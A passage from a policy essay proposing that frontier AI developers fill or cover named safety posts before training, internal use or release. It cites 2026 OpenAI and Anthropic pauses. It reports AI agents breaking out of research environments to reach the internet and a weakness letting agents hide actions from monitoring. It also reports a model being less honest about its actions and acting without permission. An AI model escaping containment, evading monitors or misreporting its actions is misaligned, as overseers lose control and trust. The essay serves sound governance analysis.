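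Companies should also update these dates more often than the Code requires. Signatories must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something material changes, and must consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. A threshold 13 months away falls outside that period, but is only one month away by the next annual assessment. With a lead time of 11 months, the company would start its search 10 months late. A quarterly review would avoid such a long delay.

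### OpenAI's seven months from High to Critical

The time between thresholds can be shorter than the fictional company's lead time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at Critical. With the right tools, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company that needed 11 months and started recruiting on the day of its first High launch would have been about four months late for Critical.

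In practice OpenAI had less than seven months, because by early August it had already announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and its policy requires safeguards at that level during development. But OpenAI presumably knew about the February model's abilities some time before launching it, which would have given it more time. One interval at one company is also a weak basis for predicting the next.

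OpenAI found its Head of Preparedness within about two months, which was quick compared with the fictional case. But it filled the post in February, the same month it launched its first High model, so the new head can have had little influence on that model's safeguards.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI had forecast the change. The public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU and California describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but gives no dates beside them for reaching the next tier. The AI Office may have seen such dates, since signatories must give it the full version.

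### Staffing conditions

A hiring schedule has little force if the company can proceed with development while the post is empty. A staffing condition is a rule that a stage of development may not start until the company has filled or covered named posts. The version below is an illustration.

| Stage | Posts to fill or cover | Power the post-holders need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Heads of containment and alignment, and an executive on call | To stop the run at any hour |
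| Internal use | The same posts, plus the head of monitoring | To limit what the model can reach, or withdraw it |
| Release | An evaluation lead for each risk near a threshold, the head of safeguards and an incident lawyer | To hold the release until they agree or the board overrules them in writing |

A post is filled when its holder has shown the required level of competence, finished induction and received the necessary authority in writing. In the worked case, the new specialist signs the contract in month 4, but the post would not be filled until month 6. A post is covered when a named deputy or outside specialist who meets the same tests holds it for a limited time. A post that has only been advertised is neither filled nor covered. Twelve weeks seems a reasonable limit for cover, and is the limit British financial rules set for cover without a regulator's approval.

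Some waivers are sensible. A biologist's resignation shouldn't stop a company from releasing a small model weaker than last year's. But the executive who wants to start the stage shouldn't grant the waiver. The chief executive could grant waivers for training and internal use, after a written opinion from the executive who monitors risk. Only the board's safety committee should grant them for a release, or for any model at the company's highest tier.

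One page is enough to record a waiver. It should name the empty post, the decisions it affects, who will make them instead, what restrictions apply, who objected and when the waiver ends. The fictional company might let training start without a head of containment for 30 days, provided the model has no internet access and the head of security covers the post. If the head of alignment objects, the waiver includes her reasons. The training run stops after 30 days unless the board's committee signs a new waiver. Internal audit should receive a copy before the run starts, so nobody can write the justification afterwards.

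When a post-holder leaves, a run already under way could continue under the deputy. The company should not start a larger run, give the model new tools or move to the next stage until an assessor has confirmed that the deputy meets the required level. If there is no deputy, the company should have a few days to find cover before it has to pause the work that depends on the post. OpenAI named an interim head of safety when the previous one left in July 2026. A staffing condition would have required a written assessment of her competence in the areas she took over.

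No frontier developer appears to publish conditions like these. METR compared twelve safety policies and identified nine common elements, none of which concerns staffing. Any conditions the policies set for halting development depend on a model's abilities and the safeguards against them. METR was looking for shared elements, so it could have left out a rule that only one company had, and some policies have changed since its December 2025 comparison. The nearest thing to a precedent is Anthropic's 2025 promise to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, but it did not commit the company to stop work if the post became vacant.

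### OpenAI's training pauses and the terms for resuming

OpenAI twice stopped training in 2026 and set terms for resuming it, so a frontier developer can evidently do both. The first pause followed the Hugging Face hack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed restricted code execution again, then decided which workloads could resume, one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

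Under those requirements, one compromised workload must not be enough to open a route to the internet. OpenAI must also monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and acknowledges that the security work brought "great cost and delays". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety during this period.

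OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found software flaws and misconfigurations that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

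The published terms for resuming are all about systems, and none requires the company to fill a post. But the 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert is hard to meet without enough people in the safety, security and research teams. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on shift at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about 13 across the three teams. On-call duty takes fewer people, but a single expert could not do it for long.

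Both pauses were far too short for hiring. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of the six months the fictional company needs to recruit and induct a specialist. A company can use a pause that short to repair systems and reassign staff, but it can hire a new specialist only if the search is nearly over.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met its terms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An outside check matters just as much for a staffing condition, because a company in a hurry to restart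 has a reason to rate a new appointee generously.

OpenAI has since begun to turn its emergency measures into regular procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how much risk remains. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines don't cover release or internal use. In November, though, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal use and release.

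These reviews would be the easiest place to add staffing conditions. Each safety case could include the names of the people who judged its main arguments, evidence of their competence, and any relevant posts that were vacant at the time. Reviewers would then see any vacancies before approving the next stage.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A developer can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned from a scenario in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if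 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That reasoning has some merit, since a careful company that stops for a year may let a less careful one overtake it. But it is a weaker argument against a staffing condition. Nobody could know how long a pause under the old promise would last, because ending it depended on unsolved research. A pause for lack of staff ends when a qualified person takes the post, and the company can shorten it by starting its search early.

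Anthropic has continued to slow down in practice. Besides the pauses that followed its 2026 incidents, it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Developers seem more willing to accept a short pause with a clear end than an open-ended promise, so staffing conditions that allow temporary waivers may last longer than absolute ones. But these conditions could become meaningless if the company grants a waiver every time, so it should publish how many it grants each year.

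### Objections to staffing conditions

Any condition that can delay a launch may weaken a company's competitive position. OpenAI says its pause had this effect, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest about its actions than the previous model and more likely to proceed without permission. thezvi thought this left Anthropic in a strong position (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

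Staffing conditions cost much less than this if the company plans ahead. OpenAI advertised a top base pay of $555,000 a year for its Head of Preparedness. Hiring someone at that salary four months early adds $185,000 in base pay, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a model. The condition becomes expensive if the company starts early and still can't find anyone, which is quite possible in such a small field. If the condition is published, rivals could also delay a launch by hiring away one person. Trained deputies are the best protection against that. The company could also give the names of post-holders to the AI Office and keep them out of public documents.

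Developers would lose less ground to rivals if they all had the same staffing conditions. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews. A staffing condition with a similar clause would last only until a competitor ignored it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could write one set of conditions for all its members.

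Staffing conditions could also encourage nominal appointments. A few weeks before a launch, a company might give an agreeable manager the title of head of containment and declare the post filled. Requiring evidence from an exercise makes this harder, provided that the assessor doesn't work for the team that wants to launch. Internal audit could also ask six months later which decisions the new head had changed or delayed. If there were none, that would be suspicious but not proof of a sham, since the head may have had nothing to object to. A determined company could probably still get round the condition, but this would leave more evidence than ignoring a vacancy does today.

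Small developers can't afford a separate executive for every risk. The Code lets small and mid-sized companies comply in simpler ways and may exempt them from some reporting. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations and adds stricter measures as models improve. Staffing conditions could likewise apply only once a model comes close to a dangerous threshold. Until then, one person could hold several posts, and a few companies could share an outside biologist.

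A small company whose model does reach such a threshold should meet the same conditions as a large one, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a company of 50 people. If the company can't afford the staff, it could still sell its existing models while it looks for a partner who can supply the expertise.
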